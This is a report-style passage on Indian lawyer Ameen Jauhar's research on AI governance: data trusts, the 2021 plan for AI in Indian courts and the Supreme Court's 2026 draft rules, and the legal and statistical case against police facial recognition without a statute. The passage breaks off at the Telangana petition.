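# Ameen Jauhar: career and views on AI in Indian courts, policing and public services

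## Career, institutions and co-authors

Ameen Jauhar is an Indian lawyer and policy researcher who works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) and data. He led the Centre for Applied Law and Technology Research (ALTR), a group within the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy (Vidhi), a think tank in New Delhi. The work covers courts, police forces and airports, where Indian authorities introduced AI while the country had no law dedicated to it. Vidhi's *Leveraging Responsible Tech* counted over 20 Indian states using facial recognition, software that compares a face in an image with stored faces, for policing and other purposes such as enforcing COVID-19 rules.

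There was no statute to interpret, so Jauhar and his colleagues mostly argued about what the rules should be, and some of their research went directly to government bodies. He wrote much of this work with co-authors or as part of a team whose members were not named, so it matters who signed each paper.

### Education and early work

Jauhar graduated in law from the W.B. National University of Juridical Sciences in 2012. Before joining the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, he worked in the regulatory and policy team of J. Sagar Associates, a law firm. He also practised before the Supreme Court of India, the Delhi High Court and various tribunals. After his law degree he took an MSc, with distinction, at the Institute of Education at University College London, where he studied how policymakers use research evidence. These details come from his Vidhi staff profile, *Ameen Jauhar*, which gives a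 year only for the law degree and doesn't specify whether he took the MSc before or after joining Vidhi.

A second profile, *Ameen Jauhar*, from the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, also lists formal training in systematic reviews and evidence gap maps. A systematic review gathers the studies on a question by a fixed method, and an evidence gap map shows where studies exist and where they are missing. Neither of his degrees is in computing, which is relevant when the papers discuss how accurate a system is.

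By 2018 he had also worked on government litigation, meaning court cases in which the state is a party. In *Government Litigation*, a Vidhi report, Kinhal, Gupta and Chandrashekaran (2018) thank Jauhar, Arijeet Ghosh and Ajey Sangai for work on the subject that informed their own. They give no titles for that work and don't mention where Jauhar did his.

According to official sources, the government is a party to about 46 per cent of Indian court cases, which would make it the country's biggest litigant. Kinhal and colleagues distrusted the figure because it lumps village councils together with central ministries and doesn't show which cases are frivolous. The government kept a database of its own cases, but the database relied on ministries and advocates to report them, and only officials and government lawyers could log in. The report's arguments are those of its three authors, but the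 acknowledgement suggests that Jauhar came to AI in the courts through the problem of backlog and delay.

### Vidhi, JALDI and ALTR

The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy grew out of a project by a group of graduate students. In 2009–10 they sent Parliament an unsolicited report on the bill governing liability for nuclear accidents, and the committee in charge of the bill accepted many of their suggestions. They registered Vidhi as a not-for-profit company in 2013. It does legal research, helps ministries draft laws and occasionally goes to court. By its own count, it has helped draft 37 statutes and 40 sets of rules and regulations, done research for 88 government projects and worked on two pieces of litigation. The statutes include the Insolvency and Bankruptcy Code and the Aadhaar Act of 2016, the law behind India's national biometric identity scheme.

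That closeness to government helped Jauhar's work by putting ALTR's research in front of people who could act on it. It also meant that Vidhi had helped write the law for an enormous biometric database before it warned about police face scanning. Vidhi describes itself as independent, and having official clients doesn't show that any of them shaped its conclusions. But readers should know whether a public body asked for each paper.

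Jauhar worked in two of Vidhi's programmes. The older one, JALDI (Justice, Access and Lowering Delays in India), covers judicial reform, and most of its work has little to do with AI. Its outputs on the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Judicial Reforms* page include an index of how transparent the courts are, a design guide for court buildings and a plan for delivering summonses faster. Deepika Kinhal, who led JALDI, sat on expert committees set up by the Supreme Court's eCommittee, which oversees the move of Indian courts to digital systems, according to the author note to Kinhal's *On maternity benefits* (2017). Jauhar worked on JALDI's "engagement with" the Supreme Court's committees on AI and e-courts, according to Vidhi's profile. That wording doesn't establish that Jauhar was a member of either committee.

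ALTR dates from September 2020. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Centre for Applied Law and Technology Research* describes it as an interdisciplinary initiative to use technology for the public good in the Global South, where many people still lack both reliable access to technology and secure basic rights. A Vidhi job advertisement, LatestLaws' *Job Post* (2023), doesn't name ALTR but uses nearly the same phrase, and it divides the work into three areas:

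- the governance of information technology in general
- frameworks for governing data
- the ethics and governance of AI, with an India-centred approach

The post was for one year, renewable, and open to people with no more than three years' experience.

ALTR usually worked with other organisations. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, drew on ALTR's research for its 2021 principles on responsible AI and later commissioned a handbook on facial recognition at airports. Anna Roy, a senior adviser there, called Vidhi's independent research on the risks of unregulated facial recognition "insightful" and presented the commission as a result of it. Her remarks are a testimonial on Vidhi's own page about the project, but they show that a government office hired a critic. CeRAI's *Vidhi Legal* page lists Vidhi as a collaborator. ALTR also partnered with the technology institute IIIT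 Delhi and the investment firm Omidyar Network India for its work on data.

Akriti Gaur, a technology and constitutional lawyer, also led ALTR, according to the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's profile of Gaur. Neither that profile nor Jauhar's includes dates, so an unsigned ALTR document can't be attributed to Jauhar just because he once led the group.

### Data trusts

The clearest example of ALTR's work outside AI is its proposal for data trusts. In a data trust, a board manages a pool of data for a community and decides who may use it and on what terms, just as trustees in an ordinary legal trust must manage an asset for someone else's benefit. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Data Stewardship for Non-Personal Data in India* recommends such trusts for non-personal data, which doesn't identify anyone directly or indirectly, and uses bus timetables and vehicle locations as its working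 example.

The argument for a trust rests on the shortcomings of the alternatives. If whoever collects data owns it, communities may lose access to data sets they need. Open publication leaves group privacy unprotected, since data about a neighbourhood can expose its residents collectively even when no single person is identifiable. Data exchanges and marketplaces give the community too little say, and cooperatives only partly meet the need. A trust has a charter, can include people who contributed no data, and places its trustees under a legally enforceable (fiduciary) duty to act in the beneficiaries' interest.

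The position paper finds that none of three existing Indian legal forms suits the proposed trusts. It isn't clear that data can be the subject matter of a public trust. Registered societies can raise competition problems. A not-for-profit company owes no enforceable duty directly to the public and gives the public little room to take part. The paper therefore recommends a new legal category, with a registration system and an independent body to supervise the trusts and hear complaints.

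The proposal is elaborate for something nobody had yet run in India, which the paper acknowledges fairly openly. It calls for pilots first, starting with a trust for Delhi's bus data on a platform that IIIT Delhi would build. The weak point is the supply of data, without which even good trustees can do little. A government can order its own agencies to share, but private firms would need tax breaks or some other incentive, and even transit agencies may prefer to sell their data.

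According to his profile, Jauhar led the team's joint research on data trusts. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy billed him as moderator of the panel that followed the paper's release, with the secretary of the electronics and IT ministry as keynote speaker. Vidhi's summary of the paper lists no authors, so the proposal is best credited to Vidhi.

### IIT Madras and CABI

Jauhar later became an associate research fellow at the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI). He seems to have held that post alongside the one at Vidhi for a time, since his profile at WSAI, IIT Madras's school of data science and AI, lists both the fellowship and the title "Senior Resident Fellow", his rank at Vidhi. CeRAI's profile instead lists him as a fellow and as data governance lead at CABI, an international organisation that works on agricultural development. Neither profile is dated or gives a start date for any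 of these posts. The two publications on CeRAI's page are both from 2024.

Much of the information that researchers and governments gather on soils, crops and pests stays with whoever gathered it. GFAR's *Data sharing might not be easy* (2023) describes CABI helping organisations to plan for "FAIR" data (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable), often while helping donors and governments with data policy. *Harnessing the potential of data* (Mibei and Li, 2024) describes how partners in a digital plant health service in Malawi use CABI's framework to share data for a tool against pests in maize, tomato, cassava, groundnuts and banana. Neither account mentions Jauhar, but they show the kind of work the job involves, which is close to the data trust problem of how to get people to share data on terms they can accept.

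### Co-authors and credit

Five co-authors matter most for this report. Arghya Sengupta is Vidhi's founder and research director. He specialises in constitutional law and the regulation of the digital economy, and served on the Srikrishna committee, which prepared India's 2018 data protection bill, according to the author note to The Economic Times' *More structural solutions regarding lower courts are needed* (2017). Vaidehi Misra was a researcher at Vidhi, and Dhruv Somayajula was a research fellow at ALTR. Jai Vipra was a senior resident fellow at ALTR who worked mainly on the economics of online platforms, according to the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Jai Vipra* page. Vipra had earlier worked on financial technology and data commons at two other Indian research organisations. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist, heads CeRAI.

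Jauhar alone wrote a 2020 journal article on police facial recognition and the legal paper in Vidhi's three-part study of the same subject. Vipra alone wrote that study's empirical paper on the Delhi Police, including its findings on possible religious discrimination. Jauhar wrote the 2021 plan for AI in the courts with co-authors including Misra and Sengupta.

Jauhar also co-wrote the two 2024 papers on public participation in AI. CeRAI's page lists Ambreesh Parthasarathy first and Ravindran last on both. Jauhar is fourth of five authors on the case studies and third of six on the paper of principles. Somayajula co-wrote only the paper of principles.

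Jauhar is less directly linked to the government documents. NITI Aayog published its 2021 principles under its own name, and Vidhi says that ALTR contributed research to them as a team. Vidhi also credits the airport handbook to ALTR as a team. These texts are better evidence of what his group told the government than of what Jauhar himself thinks.

### The Puttaswamy test and two kinds of face matching

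Much of the later argument turns on a constitutional test. In August 2017, in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, nine judges of the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Indian constitution protects privacy as a fundamental right. The right has limits, and the leading opinion set out what the state must show before it intrudes:

1. A law authorises the intrusion.
2. The state is pursuing a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime.
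3. The means are proportionate to that aim.

The state has to pass every step, so a police force with an excellent reason but no law authorising its action fails at the first. The court developed the third step in its 2018 ruling on the Aadhaar scheme, when it asked, among other things, whether a less intrusive measure would have worked as well.

How intrusive a face scan is depends partly on whether the software is used for verification or identification. Verification, or 1:1 matching, checks a person's claimed identity by comparing their face with one stored face, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification, or 1:n matching, compares a face with many stored faces to find out whose it is, as when police search a crowd for suspects. People in the crowd haven't claimed an identity and may not know that a camera is there.

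A 1:1 check and a gallery search also differ in how often they produce false matches. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. In a 1:1 check, an impostor would get through about once in 100,000 tries. If the software searches a gallery of *n* faces for a stranger who isn't in it, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*. With 100,000 faces, that is about 63 per cent. With a million, the search would return ten wrong people on average. Real systems raise the matching threshold to reduce such errors, but this makes them miss more true matches.

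## The 2021 plan for AI in Indian courts

On 15 April 2021 Chief Justice S. A. Bobde released a strategy paper, "Responsible AI for the Indian Justice System", at an online event. Jauhar wrote it with Vaidehi Misra and Arghya Sengupta of Vidhi and the computer scientists Partha P. Chakrabarti and Saptarishi Ghosh of IIT Kharagpur and Kripabandhu Ghosh of the Indian Institute of Science Education and Research in Kolkata. Vidhi prepared it jointly with a new legal institute at the research organisation TCG CREST, according to TCG CREST's *Launch of strategy paper on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Although the chief justice released the paper, it had no official status, and Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Launch of Strategy Paper* (2021) calls it a "conversation starter".

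By then the Supreme Court was already trying out AI. In November 2019 it had introduced SUVAS, which translates rulings from English into other Indian languages. It was also working on SUPACE, a portal meant to mine data, help with legal research and project how a case will progress, as ThePrint's *Using AI tools in judicial process can improve justice delivery* explains. So Jauhar and his co-authors spent little time on whether courts should adopt AI and wanted to make its adoption more orderly.

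### Data, paperwork and aids to decisions

The plan starts with data because machine learning tools for courts would learn from court records. *Responsible AI for the Indian Justice System*, Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's summary of the paper, describes open and accessible judicial data as the precondition for everything else. The paper recommended that the data be machine-readable and contain nothing sensitive, and that the judiciary set the rules for sharing it. Meeting these requirements together is difficult because court files are full of names, injuries and family disputes.

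If the data were available, narrow AI tools could take over administrative work such as scheduling hearings, drawing up cause lists (the lists of cases for the day), handling e-filing, sorting cases by priority and notifying the parties. Other tools would help judges decide cases by finding precedents, identifying the key points of fact and law, and speeding up high-volume matters such as traffic fines and compensation for motor accidents. The paper also proposed chatbots to explain legal rights cheaply to potential litigants.

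Administrative work is harder to separate from judging than this suggests. The paper classes the discovery and review of evidence as administrative, but a judge may never see a document that the software misses. Sorting cases by priority also matters a good deal to the people whose cases are placed last.

The paper's survey of other countries ranges from modest tools to startling ones. Singapore transcribes hearings in real time, Austria manages documents with AI, Malaysia uses it to support sentencing, and Estonia, according to Vidhi, has a "robot judge" for small claims. The Estonian example is wrong. In February 2022, Estonia's justice ministry stated that it had no project or ambition to replace human judges with AI, and that it was looking at automating procedural steps. The international press had carried the story since 2019, so the paper was not alone in repeating it. But it was the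 survey's clearest case of software deciding disputes by itself, and without it the foreign evidence mostly supports using AI to assist courts.

### Risks now and later

Some of the risks the paper describes would arise with the first tools. If nobody can explain how a system reached its output, a losing party can't properly challenge that output. Systems also tend to repeat the biases in the records they learn from, and developers may add their own.

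The third short-term worry is the judge's autonomy. The paper cites research that people tend to use computer aids to save effort more than to improve their decisions. An overloaded judge might therefore adopt the software's answer without thinking it through. Although the paper recommends decision-support tools, it warns that they could make adjudication worse.

The paper also describes a longer-term risk of "value lock-in", in which the law stagnates and is not revised when needed. This would happen through a loop in which software trained on past judgments recommends what past courts did, judges follow it, and their rulings become the next round of training data. Such a loop might prevent rulings like *Puttaswamy*, the 2017 privacy case in which nine judges overruled two older decisions, by benches of eight and six, that had denied a constitutional right to privacy. A tool built to follow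 the most authoritative precedent would have recommended against that result.

The other long-term fear is that courts that rely heavily on AI will become a weaker check on the executive and the legislature. Government funding could be one cause. The Press Information Bureau, the government's information office, describes court AI as part of a state-funded programme, eCourts Phase III, and the government is also a party to a great many cases. Funding a tool that recommends outcomes would be harder to defend than funding a translation tool, which doesn't give a ministry any say over judgments.

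The summary's list of risks does not include AI tools inventing case law, a risk that has since become prominent. The paper came out before ChatGPT. By June 2026, the Supreme Court and several high courts had complained about invented case law, some of which had influenced judgments, according to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026).

### The roadmap and the charter

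The roadmap runs roughly in this order:

1. Adopt a charter that safeguards due process and constitutional rights.
2. Consult widely, so that lawyers in particular trust the process.
3. Fund research on governance and plan how to build up the courts' own skills.
4. Enlarge the Supreme Court's AI committee, publish open datasets and draw on private developers.
5. Pilot a first generation of tools for administrative work.
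6. Evaluate their impact and feed the lessons back.
7. Use those lessons to build a second generation of tools aimed at decision-making.

The paper has a draft charter attached, whose principles serve three aims: improving the delivery of justice, securing individual rights, and keeping the system open to revision. The third aim is presumably meant to address value lock-in, though a principle won't stop lock-in unless someone also checks whether judges still depart from the software.

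Motor accident compensation shows what the stages would mean in practice. The paper chose it because the tribunal's role is limited and rarely involves interpreting the law. Since the Supreme Court's 2009 ruling in *Sarla Verma v. Delhi Transport Corporation*, tribunals have calculated a family's loss of support with a formula:

loss = annual income × (1 − share the victim spent on themselves) × multiplier for the victim's age

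For example, if a man of 32 who earned 20,000 rupees a month dies and leaves a wife and two children, the tribunal starts with his annual income of 240,000 rupees. It deducts a third because he had three dependants, then multiplies the remaining 160,000 rupees by 16, the multiplier for his age. This gives 2.56 million rupees before additions such as future earnings.

A first-generation tool would check that the family had filed the right documents and list the case for hearing. The court would then measure how often the tool wrongly flagged a file as incomplete, and whether claims finished sooner. If the results were good, a second-generation tool could pull out the man's age, income and dependants, suggest who was liable and propose a sum.

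Estimating the man's income is harder than doing the arithmetic. If he sold vegetables and had no payslips, the software might estimate his income from past awards. If it put the figure at 10,000 rupees a month, the family would get half as much, and a judge who only checked the multiplication wouldn't notice. The claim is therefore less mechanical than the paper suggests, which is a reason to test the tool on people with informal incomes before anyone relies on its figures.

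### From assistance to deciding cases

The main dispute is whether the second generation should ever go beyond helping a judge. The paper leaves this open, saying that lessons from the administrative tools are necessary before "potentially" creating more complex algorithmic decision-making tools.

The Supreme Court has since produced two documents of its own. One is the *White Paper on AI*, which the court's research unit, the Centre for Research and Planning, issued in November 2025. Vivek G., in *India's Supreme Court Releases Landmark White Paper*, reports that it sets out ethical, technical and institutional guidelines, and likens it to a roadmap for the next decade. It covers similar topics to the 2021 paper, but the court's own staff wrote it.

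On 3 June 2026, the Supreme Court of India's AI committee published the draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* for comment. Under the draft, AI may only assist, and judges keep sole authority over law and fact. The draft forbids courts to reach any outcome through algorithms alone. It also bans risk scores, such as estimates of whether an accused person will flee or reoffend. No authority may relax these bans.

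The draft bars AI from adjudicating or sentencing without a human in the loop, meaning a person who must review the output and keeps the final decision. The Pioneer overstated this when it reported that the draft strictly forbids using AI to reach judgments or sentences. The draft also instructs a judicial committee to develop and deploy tools "to assist in adjudication". Most of what the 2021 paper proposed for its second generation could therefore go ahead, provided that a judge approves the output.

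Under the draft, the motor accident tool could plainly check documents, with approval. It is less clear whether the tool could propose a sum. That might count as advice to the judge, but the draft also prohibits "dispute-outcome prediction" without defining it, and a proposed award looks rather like a prediction of the outcome.

The larger difference is in pace. The 2021 plan was to try administrative tools first and go further only if those worked well. The 2026 draft has no such sequence. It presumes in favour of responsible adoption, includes a principle titled "Innovation over Restraint", and requires courts to record their reasons for refusing a tool. It does include the evaluation that the 2021 paper asked for, but applies it to each tool separately, through an impact assessment before approval and an audit at least once a year.

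The paper called for open datasets, but the draft requires approval before anyone trains a system on personal data, and written authorisation before sensitive records leave the court's systems. The draft seems more realistic given the sensitive personal information in court files, though outside researchers will have less data to work with.

The draft proposes much more than a larger committee. It would create a permanent apex body with five committees under it, an AI committee in every high court, and a research centre whose experts would include fellows from think tanks. The draft doesn't cite the 2021 paper, and most people would propose a charter, committees and audits for a court adopting AI, so none of this shows that Jauhar and his co-authors shaped the rules.

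### How much a human reviewer protects

The whole draft depends on having a human in the loop, and the sharpest criticism concerns that person. Takshashila, an Indian policy institution, welcomed the draft as "thoughtful" but argued that a nominal reviewer is a weak safeguard. People who supervise automated systems come to trust them too much, and they pay less attention as the system gets more reliable. A judge who only skims hundreds of AI summaries therefore protects no one. The 2021 paper had raised much the same concern about overworked judges.

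The draft defines a human in the loop as mandatory review, but another regulation weakens the safeguard further by letting the responsible officer skip verification if they record their reasons in writing. It isn't clear how to reconcile the two provisions. The judge must still evaluate the output independently on questions of adjudication and sentencing.

Takshashila wants each tool's assessment to test the quality of human oversight. The software would show a confidence level for each answer and require the reviewer to do more than click "approve". Courts would also log how often officers accept or override the software, and would investigate any officer who never overrides it.

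The log is a good idea, but its figures would need careful reading. If a tool errs in one case out of 100 on average, a judge who catches every error still has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of finding nothing to override in 100 cases. A careful judge and a careless one can therefore have identical records over a short period. Courts could tell them apart by planting known errors and checking which judges catch them.

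The draft requires courts to audit their AI systems in-house and forbids them to share code or data with outsiders for audits. Takshashila argues that this confuses confidentiality with independence, since security-cleared outside auditors could be bound to secrecy. It also asks for test results to be broken down by caste, religion, sex, language and other categories, arguing that no system trained on historical judgments will be free of bias.

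*Commitments Without Architecture* (2026), a law journal article, criticises the draft for giving harmed litigants only a limited remedy. They can make a special application to the court only if the harm came from a prohibited use of AI. Translation is a permitted use, so a litigant harmed by a mistranslated witness statement would have to rely on ordinary legal remedies, which the draft preserves.

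Some critics, including the Alternative Law Forum, an Indian legal group, ask whether AI belongs in the justice system as well as how courts should use it. The 2021 paper mostly passed over the first question. The association of advocates who file cases in the Supreme Court also urged caution, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026).

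### How courts have adopted AI so far

In practice, Indian courts haven't followed the roadmap's order of rules first and pilots second. DAKSH, an Indian research group that studies the courts, found in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Judiciary* (2022) that the public knew about court AI mainly from press releases and judges' statements. *AI For Justice*, a study the United Nations Development Programme published with DAKSH and the Digital Futures Lab in February 2026, says that AI often enters the Indian legal sector, including the courts, through experiments or through "shadow" use, meaning use outside any official scheme. It also reports isolated pilots without clear objectives, documentation or evaluation.

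That last finding is the most damaging for the 2021 plan because the plan's second generation depends on what courts learn from the first, and they can't learn much from a pilot with no stated objective.

Most use stays close to the first generation. As of September 2025, Indian courts had a backlog of over 50 million cases and were using AI mainly to save time on routine tasks, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas*. The atlas also records a trademark case, *Christian Louboutin v. The Shoe Boutique*, in which the Delhi High Court held that a chatbot's answers can't be the basis for deciding questions of fact or law.

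Jagran, a Hindi newspaper, reported on 24 November 2026 that SUVAS now translates judgments into more than 15 languages. It described SUPACE, whose work is closer to a judge's own reasoning than translation is, as still experimental more than five years after the paper discussed it, although the Press Information Bureau had listed it in February among the tools supporting the courts.

Kerala has gone furthest with transcription. Its high court adopted an AI policy in 2025 and has made the tool Adalat AI mandatory for recording witness testimony across the state, Jagran reports. An error in a transcript can affect a case through all its appeals. The draft regulations class the recording of evidence as an adjudicatory function and require an officer to certify each transcript.

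Chief Justice Surya Kant argued against a ban in remarks covered by Hindustan Times' *Ban on AI neither practicable nor wise, says CJI Surya Kant* (2026) on 21 November. He said a ban would drive AI use underground, where courts would have little chance to guide or examine it. He also warned that a fluent answer isn't necessarily accurate. UNDP's finding of shadow use suggests that some AI use is already underground.

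The court extended the deadline for comments on its rules to 15 July 2026, and Jagran was still calling them a draft in late November. The chief justice of each high court would choose when the final rules took effect in the courts below it, so they wouldn't start everywhere at once.

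## The case against police facial recognition without a law

The Supreme Court has published draft rules for AI in the courts, but Indian police forces adopted facial recognition with hardly any public rules. Jauhar's objection starts from this lack of rules. He introduced it in *Facing Up To the Risks of Automated Facial-Recognition Technologies* (2021), a primer in the 2020 volume of the Indian Journal of Law and Technology that also compares India with the European Union and the United States. He argued it at greater length in *Indian Law Enforcement's Ongoing Usage of Automated Facial Recognition Tech* (2021), the first of three Vidhi working papers on the subject, which Vidhi describes as non-commissioned.

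### The argument

A face scan collects personal information, so under *Puttaswamy* the state needs a law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means before it scans anyone. Jauhar found no statute that authorised police to use the software or limited how they used it. When a digital rights group, the Internet Freedom Foundation, challenged plans for a national system, the National Crime Records Bureau (NCRB) cited a 2009 cabinet note as its authority. Parliament doesn't vote on cabinet notes, and Marda (2020), in *View*, had already objected that such a note isn't law. If the note isn't law, police use of the software fails the first requirement, and a court needn't weigh its benefits.

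Older case law supports this. In *Kharak Singh v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (1962), the Supreme Court struck down night visits by police to the homes of "history-sheeters", people whom police keep on file as likely offenders. The police had relied on their own regulations, which the court refused to treat as law. *Puttaswamy* overruled the 1962 decision on privacy but not on this point.

The police's general powers to prevent crime may not be enough to make facial recognition lawful, even if a camera is just a tool for using those powers. In the *Bridges* case, about live face scanning in Cardiff, the English High Court accepted that ordinary police powers covered the cameras. The Court of Appeal still ruled the scanning unlawful in 2020 because the rules left officers too free to choose whom to look for and where.

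Jauhar also objects to reuse. He argues that someone who provides a photograph for a passport has agreed only to that use, and that using it to train a face-matching algorithm goes beyond that consent. In Delhi, police obtained facial recognition software to find missing children, then told an applicant in 2020 that they were using it for investigations, according to The Hindu's *Delhi Police's use of facial recognition technology*.

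He also argues that surveillance deters protest, which the constitution protects as part of free expression. He cites police scanning protesters, or planning to, in Hong Kong in 2019, at the Black Lives Matter marches in the United States, and at the Delhi protests against India's 2019 citizenship law. This is the least well-evidenced part of his argument because the examples don't show how many people stayed at home as a result, though that number is hard to measure.

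The last objection is procedural. Article 21 of the constitution lets the state take away liberty only through a "procedure established by law", and since *Maneka Gandhi* (1978) the courts have required that procedure to be fair, just and reasonable. Without rules on when police may scan or what they must do with a match, a person could be prosecuted based on a tool that officers used at their own discretion.

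A one-line statute could cure the first defect, but Parliament would also have to write in limits to address reuse, protest and arbitrary procedure.

### Matches as evidence

Jauhar also asked whether prosecutors could use a facial recognition match in court, a question he had found nobody else discussing. Sections 65A and 65B of the Indian Evidence Act, 1872 governed "electronic records". He read them as covering electronic substitutes for paper documents, such as emails and recordings, and argued that an algorithm's prediction is not such a substitute. He wanted Parliament to amend the Evidence Act and the Code of Criminal Procedure.

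The argument about admissibility is open to challenge, because a saved match score seems to count as an electronic record. The Evidence Act took its definition of that term from the Information Technology Act, 2000, whose definition includes "data generated" in electronic form. His second point is stronger. The Evidence Act's sections on electronic records set conditions for admitting a record but provide no test of whether the software was accurate or biased.

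The Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, the 2023 statute that replaced the Evidence Act in July 2024, doesn't fill that gap. Its section 63 replaces section 65B, covers more kinds of devices and storage, and requires a certificate signed by an expert that includes a hash value, or digital fingerprint, of the file. The hash helps show that nobody has altered the file since the hash was generated, but it can't show that the software identified the right person.

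Police began using facial recognition before the law on it was settled. After riots in Jahangirpuri, Delhi, in 2022, they used face matching to place suspects at the scene and planned to present the images in court, as Jignasa Sinha reported for The Indian Express. They had charged 37 people and sent over 25 of them to a forensic laboratory, where staff photographed them in the same poses as in the CCTV footage. Matching the poses should improve the comparison, but police had already picked out the people being compared.

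### Why searching a crowd goes wrong

False matches from a 1:n search add up quickly when police use it on a crowd. At the earlier example's rate of one false match per 100,000 comparisons, a gallery of only 10,000 faces gives each innocent passer-by about a 9.5 per cent chance of triggering a false match. If 20,000 such people walk past, police get false alerts on about 1,900 of them.

If the crowd also included 20 wanted people and the software caught 18 of them, an officer responding to an alert would have less than a 1 per cent chance of stopping the right person. Police could require a closer match. If that cut false matches to one in 10 million comparisons, they would get only about 20 false alerts, but they would also miss more of the wanted people.

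Jauhar wanted police to disclose the threshold they use because of that trade-off. In 2022 Delhi Police told the Internet Freedom Foundation that they treated matches above 80 per cent similarity as positive. The public can learn little from this figure, since a similarity score isn't the probability that two pictures show the same person.

On the street, poor light, odd angles and old photographs make matching harder and add to the errors, and pedestrians don't hold still for the camera as people do when unlocking a phone. Jauhar also cited a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru to argue that the software makes more mistakes with darker-skinned faces, especially women's. That study tested whether programs could tell a face's gender, which is a different task from matching identities. Better evidence came in 2019, when the US standards agency NIST found that false match rates varied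 widely by sex and country of birth in many systems.

### Who would bear the errors in Delhi

The second working paper, *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology for Policing in Delhi* (Vipra, 2021), examines whether Muslims would bear more of the harm. Vipra mapped the city's population onto police station areas and treated the least populated fifth, 34 areas with under 46,000 residents each, as the most heavily policed. She set aside 14 of these because they had few civilian residents or housed important government or diplomatic buildings. Nearly half of the remaining 20 had an estimated Muslim share above Delhi's average of 12.86 per cent.

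From this and the history of biased policing, she concluded that facial recognition would almost inevitably affect Muslims disproportionately. The map alone is not enough to support that conclusion, because about half of all areas would exceed the average even if Muslim residents were spread fairly evenly. The finding would be significant if far fewer of the less policed areas exceeded it, which is plausible because Muslims in Delhi are concentrated in certain neighbourhoods. Counting only residents also overstates how heavily police cover Old Delhi, because many people come there to shop and work.

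Vipra also said the data couldn't prove that anyone had placed police stations in order to over-police Muslims. Her data on CCTV cameras were incomplete and showed only that the cameras were unevenly distributed. She didn't measure how often the software misidentified people, so her study is a forecast of who would be exposed to errors.

### Records requests and private suppliers

Between November 2020 and March 2021, the researchers also filed applications under the Right to Information (RTI) Act to find out what police in Hyderabad, Delhi, Mumbai and Punjab had bought. Three of the four forces gave sparse information. When asked for notifications, memos or minutes about the decision to use the software, police most often replied that no such documents existed.

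*Procurement of Facial Recognition Technology for Law Enforcement in India* (Jauhar and Vipra, 2021), the third working paper, reports the results of the second round, which went to four forces between July and September 2021. Tamil Nadu, Punjab and Telangana sent no substantive reply. Surat's police denied having any agreement with the Japanese company NEC, although NEC had announced in 2015 that it was supplying them and had quoted their commissioner.

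Jauhar and Vipra inferred that either Surat had used the system without a contract or the news reports were false. But another body, such as the state government or a contractor, could have signed the deal. Jauhar and Vipra had picked the forces from press reports and companies' own claims, and they lacked the time and money to appeal against any of the refusals. So the two rounds show secrecy in a handful of forces, but not how the other states behave.

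Without contracts to examine, the paper had to rely heavily on press reports and on the example of Clearview AI, an American company that built its database from pictures on the open internet. Clearview offered police free trials and cheap licences. The paper argues that such discounts lead police to use the technology more than the public interest justifies, because the price doesn't reflect the harm to the people under surveillance. It presumes that Indian firms with venture capital can offer similar deals, but gives no Indian prices.

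The paper reports that Chennai police scanned a group of people who were quarrelling, found that one had pending cases, and considered this a success story. In another of its examples, the Indian firm Staqu advertised software to detect "unnecessary loitering" beside a picture of a homeless man. The paper also warns that a supplier could alter search results, as Clearview did when it blocked matches for a journalist who was investigating it.

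Jauhar and Vipra made five recommendations:

1. Publish every agreement, including the databases, accuracy, cost and liability terms.
2. Set standards for the algorithms and rules on who may handle data and results.
3. Pass a data protection law that assigns liability for breaches and limits the government's power to exempt itself.
4. Put surveillance under judicial control, with the US foreign intelligence court as an example.
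5. Involve the public, at a minimum by asking Parliament for a facial recognition law.

The fourth is hard to reconcile with the first, since the American court works largely in secret and usually hears only the government's side. Publishing the contracts looks the most useful, and police could do it without waiting for Parliament. More recent reporting suggests there is a lot to publish. In *Banned in Europe, Scanning Faces in India*, The Reporters' Collective used company documents and local partners to trace software from the Spanish firm Herta to hundreds of railway stations, Delhi's Tihar prison complex and Ahmedabad's city control rooms.

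### Ban, halt or regulation

The three working papers differ on whether police should use facial recognition at all. Jauhar opened the first with a call from Michelle Bachelet, then the UN human rights chief, for a moratorium at peaceful protests, but left the choice between a ban, a moratorium and regulation to public debate. Vipra, in a paper Jauhar didn't sign, called for a halt in Delhi until the public and its representatives had examined equality and over-policing. The joint paper's demands for contract terms and standards only make sense if some use continues.

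Supporters of a ban think regulation would not fix the problem. The Wire's *We Need to Ban Facial Recognition Altogether, Not Just Regulate Its Use* argues that police once had to suspect someone before collecting data on them, whereas automated surveillance collects data first and analyses it to generate suspicion. On this view, a statute would legalise the practice without changing it. Amnesty International's *Facial Recognition Threatens Your Human Rights* also calls for an end to the technology's use.

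On the other side, Priya Vedavalli, Prakhar Misra and colleagues report in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement in India* that police see immense benefits in using the technology to trace criminals, and they propose measures to limit the dangers to privacy. Takshashila also favoured regulated use in 2025, and later criticised the courts' draft rules.

Much of the argument depends on whether facial recognition improves policing. Jauhar noted in 2021 that the evidence was mostly anecdotal, and he left the question outside the series. Under *Puttaswamy* the state has to justify the intrusion, so the lack of stronger evidence favours a halt. But a complete halt would prevent anyone from measuring any benefits in the field, unless the law allowed limited trials.

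### The Telangana petition and data protection

The argument reached the Telangana High Court in December 2021, when S. Q. Masood, a Muslim social activist, filed a petition. Police in Hyderabad had stopped him on a scooter with his father-in-law, told them to take off their masks and photographed them with a tablet, according to an account carried by the Social Science Research Council. Masood asked what had happened to the picture and got no reply.

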